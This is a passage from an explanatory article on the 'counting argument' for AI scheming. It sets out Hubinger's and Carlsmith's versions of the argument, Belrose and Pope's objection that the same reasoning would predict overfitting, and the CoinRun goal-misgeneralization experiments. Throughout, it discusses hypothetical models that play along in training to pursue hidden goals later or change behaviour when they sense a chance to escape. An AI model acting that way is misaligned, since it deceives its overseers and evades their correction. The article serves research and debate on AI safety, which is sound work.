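He uses the count as a rough measure of simplicity, since it takes fewer bits to pick out some member of a larger class. Steven Byrnes later illustrated the idea with a program that begins "The goal is". If the program stops there, whatever bits come next become its goal. If spelling out "helpfulness" takes 100 bits, the program that stops early has $2^{100}$ times as many versions as the one that spells it out. Nearly all of those versions have some other goal, and a capable enough model with any of those goals could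 do well in training by scheming.

Hubinger also compares the simplest model of each kind. He divides a model into a picture of the world, a planning procedure and an objective. Every kind needs the first two, so only the objectives differ in length. A Christ's objective has to include everything the developers want, so it gets longer as the task gets more complicated, while a Pascal's objective can stay short, such as collecting gold coins for ever.

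A schemer needs more computation, because it has to work out that behaving well now will get it what it wants later. Hubinger accepts that a preference for fast computation would count against schemers, but he thinks that imposing one would make models worse at their tasks. He cites translation models, in which networks barely large enough to fit the training data did worst on new text. Carlsmith argues that any capable model has to represent ideas such as honesty and human values in detail, so a schemer saves only the bits that a non-schemer needs to make one of those ideas its goal. He guesses that the schemer's extra reasoning outweighs this saving.

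Nobody has measured either effect in a real model. Hubinger described the problem as some number of bits "underwater" and did not know how many. Ten bits would mean odds of about 1,000 to one in favour of schemers, which developers might overcome with a modest change to training, while ten thousand bits would mean odds of about $10^{3{,}010}$ to one.

His count applies only if training ends at much the same solution whatever path it takes. For the case where the path matters, he argues that a half-trained model will have rough goals, and that making them long-term is a small change that immediately improves its performance. That argument doesn't depend on the count. Carlsmith discusses similar arguments, and he objected that Belrose and Pope's essay left them out.

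### The strict and hazy arguments

Carlsmith's example is a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins during an *episode*, the period over which training pushes it to do well. A non-schemer could do well by valuing those coins, something that almost always accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any goal for what happens after the episode ends. His "strict counting argument" runs as follows.

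1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward.
2. Schemers can earn it with a very wide range of goals, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue them.
3. So more schemers than non-schemers earn high reward.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith does not rely on this version, because he is not sure how to justify the last step. If $N_s$ schemers and $N_n$ non-schemers earn high reward, and training finds each one with an average probability of $w_s$ or $w_n$, the odds of getting a schemer are

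$$\frac{N_s}{N_n}\times\frac{w_s}{w_n}.$$

The strict argument estimates the first ratio and treats the second as 1. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob ate by counting the restaurants in his town. The town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but the count is a poor guide if Bob prefers Mexican food.

He also shows how quickly training could overcome a large initial ratio. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each training step can at least halve the number of remaining goals. Non-schemers then need only an advantage equivalent to 100 steps of this selection, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. But extra steps don't change the odds if both kinds of model earn the same reward and nothing else in training favors either one.

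Carlsmith finds one version persuasive, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids them. He does not extend this reasoning to every conceivable motive. For example, he gives little weight to the possibility that a model plays along in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, since so few goals lead to it. He calls the hazy counting argument unprincipled and worries that it appeals to him partly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

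### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope's counting argument for overfitting copies the strict counting argument for scheming line by line, with "networks that overfit" in place of schemers. They also wrote a parody of the hazy version, in which overfitting should get substantial weight because there are lots of ways to overfit and still do well in training. In practice, networks almost always generalise. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) adds that the scheming and overfitting arguments share a mechanism as well as a form, since both move from "most functions have some property" to "SGD will find a function with that property".

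Defenders of the strict argument might reply that goals are different because they explain behaviour. Under Michael Huemer's restricted principle of indifference, one could then spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours, and only the argument about scheming would still hold. Belrose and Pope answer that this requires a "goal slot", a separate part of the model whose contents one could swap without affecting how the rest works. They expect training to produce a bundle of habits instead, because a system that can serve any goal must store a lot of information that it never uses for its actual task.

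Even an explicit internal objective need not describe what a system does. Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital planner that asks a language model for many plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would find ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating theatre constantly and never operating. They see no reason to expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery. Carlsmith replied that people do have explicit goals that explain their actions, such as buying a ticket to New York because they want to go there. He thinks scheming is possible if AI systems plan as people do. But the habits-or-goals question only affects whether Huemer's rule could save the counting argument, and Belrose and Pope reject that rule anyway.

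Hubinger's main reply was that he had never counted functions and had been thinking of strings of bits. Belrose thought the most natural reading was that Hubinger was counting functions, grouped by the goals they correspond to. The talk leaves this unclear, because when someone asked Hubinger what he meant by "model space", he said he usually meant either the space of weights or the space of functions over all inputs.

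Belrose also argued that the counting argument is weaker when it counts something other than functions. With functions, it is at least clear why someone would think there are more schemers. The claim that more *parameter settings* produce schemers is an empirical one that could easily be false, and Belrose had seen no argument for it. Turner thinks it is far better to count parameter settings than functions, because there is some evidence that their volume predicts what SGD finds. But this requires working out how many ways a network can implement each behaviour. The closest measurements so far compare normal networks with poisoned ones, which fail on new data, whereas a schemer would do well on it.

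Carlsmith replied that it was reasonable to give overfitting substantial weight before the evidence came in. In his example, Bob's town has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and Bob spent last weekend playing golf. Counting venues would have led us to guess that he went to the cinema. Carlsmith doubts that this mistake should much change our guess about which restaurant Bob chose, unless it tells us something about his taste in food. He also asked what Belrose and Pope would use instead of indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, suspecting them all equally seems sensible, even though nobody designed the town to be fair like a die.

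This defence works better for the hazy argument than for the strict one. Giving every function equal weight left almost no probability for the accuracy that networks actually reach, so the strict forecast failed almost completely. Someone who gave overfitting a 90% chance on hazy grounds would have given good generalisation a 10% chance, which is a poor forecast but the kind of mistake that sensible people make regularly. But the hazy argument avoids refutation by being a weaker claim. In the discussion, one of the essay's authors objected that it still spreads probability roughly evenly over the possible results of training, and that it specifies the random process behind those results less precisely than the strict argument does.

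Other commenters disputed what the success of neural networks shows. Belrose and Pope write that deep learning strongly favours networks that generalise as people want, because otherwise it would not be economically useful. One commenter replied that the biases of training are not directly connected to what people want. Developers have learned roughly how networks generalise, and when one generalises badly, they collect more varied data and try again. If so, networks are useful partly because developers correct them, and developers can correct only the failures they notice.

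### What held-out data can reveal

Whatever one counts, the parallel with overfitting is limited, because a schemer generalises in the sense that matters for overfitting. It would pass the usual test, accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data, because it is trying to do well on whatever looks like training.

Suppose that a schemer and an honest model give the same outputs on all the training and test data. For a learner like Guess and Check, the relative odds of the two are then the same as under the prior. More test examples on which the two models agree would rule out many networks that overfit, but would not change these odds. The success of neural networks on held-out data therefore shows that training is more likely to produce some functions than others, but it does not directly show which of these two models is more likely.

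Neural networks' success at generalising could still be indirect evidence against scheming, if whatever produces that success also disfavours schemers. Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that accuracy in training predicts accuracy on new data even when the new data look fairly different. Carlsmith's challenge is to name the property that training prefers and show that schemers lack it. If the property is behaving the same way during and after training, a schemer might have it, since it pursues the same goal throughout. If the property is simplicity, Hubinger would say that it favours schemers.

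Belrose and Pope argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. They also argue that deep networks work like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of if-then reasoning. Both arguments are of the right kind, because they concern $w_s/w_n$ in the formula for the odds. But a model that reasons in writing can build a long chain from many short computations, so a limit on the depth of each computation may not prevent scheming.

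A figure like 0.1% would have to be supported by evidence of this kind. Rejecting the uniform count over functions removes one argument for scheming but does not provide an argument against it. Turner accepts that his criticism does not prove scheming impossible, though he thinks scheming is much less probable without this argument. He limits his claim to models that learn to predict text and then receive light training on human feedback, and explicitly excludes models that developers deliberately train to act on their own. Hubinger guesses that models trained only to predict text will not be deceptive, so the two disagree less about such models than their debate about counting suggests.

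### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple video game called CoinRun for a small test of what happens when several goals fit the training data. The player starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. They trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. Only the coin gave reward, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end.

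How often an agent picks up the coin is a misleading measure, because the coin may be in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but it may have picked up many of these coins in passing. Learning to avoid monsters and lava could explain why it did slightly better than expected. Langosco and colleagues allowed for accidental pickups by measuring how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

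They then found that moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it when it was placed elsewhere, and that moving it in more levels helped further. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

In a later discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one participant used this result against counting arguments. The participant argued that an enormous number of strange policies would match the altered levels and still fail elsewhere, but the agents learned to seek the coin, presumably because the alternatives were more complicated. That is a fair inference about this game, and the original agents support it too. They learned a wrong goal, but it was a simple one rather than a random draw from all the policies that fit.

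This kind of error was harder to correct in other tasks. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained the agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned colour rather than shape. The training data favoured neither answer, and counting the two possibilities would not have predicted such a lopsided result.

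None of these agents could have schemed, because they knew nothing about their own training. Byrnes argues that this makes CoinRun a poor guide to more capable models. Moving the coin during training corrects an agent that only wants to go right, because that agent then loses reward. A schemer that wanted to go right would fetch the coin wherever it was for as long as it believed it was in training. In his talk, Hubinger treats CoinRun as a problem that more varied training can solve, and he counts Christs, Luthers and Pascals at a stage after developers have solved it. But Byrnes accepts that counting provides negligible evidence of doom if there are other reasons to rule out scheming by a model that understands its situation.

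### Red barns and map projections

The online resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) have since presented a broader version of the argument, in which an AI may pursue something other than its training goal because there are many ways to perform well in training. An AI that learns to paint a barn red might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely a mixture of many such things. None of these preferences has to involve scheming, so CoinRun is more directly relevant to this version than to the argument about scheming.

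The participant who raised CoinRun asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out everything that deep learning already does well. For example, language models taught to follow instructions with English data can also follow instructions in other languages. A defender replied that under any reasonable guess at what training prefers, unwanted ways of generalising still greatly outnumber the wanted ones. The defender avoided the mistake in the overfitting argument by weighting the possibilities, but did not calculate the weights. The barn example makes a good case that doing well in training doesn't determine an AI's goals, but it doesn't show how probable any particular goal is.

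A post from May 2026 compares choosing what to count to choosing a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, though Africa is about 14 times larger. Similarly, describing complicated minds only by their goals can distort how common each kind appears. The post uses Bertrand's problem of the random chord to show that no way of choosing at random is automatically the right one. It recommends studying the process that produces AI systems before deciding how to describe them.

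One commenter objected that goals that are good for humans make up a tiny share of nearly every space one could choose, so uncertainty about which space to use doesn't weaken the counting argument. The post's author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments, open to the same objection. The commenter then proposed a definite space, all the possible weights of one enormous transformer, and argued that some settings would produce a superintelligent model, but surely only a vanishing fraction of those models would be friendly.

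The author found this starting point more reasonable, but answered with an example from biology. Among all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a vanishingly small fraction would produce one with legs. Yet legs have evolved repeatedly in intelligent animals, because evolution is not a random draw from those sequences. The author claims only that we do not know how hard it is to build a training process that reliably makes AI systems safe. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author accepts that counts provide some evidence, though the evidence is weaker the less the counts reflect how developers actually train these systems. The commenter had already made a similar point, that counting is somewhat informative but almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the odds.
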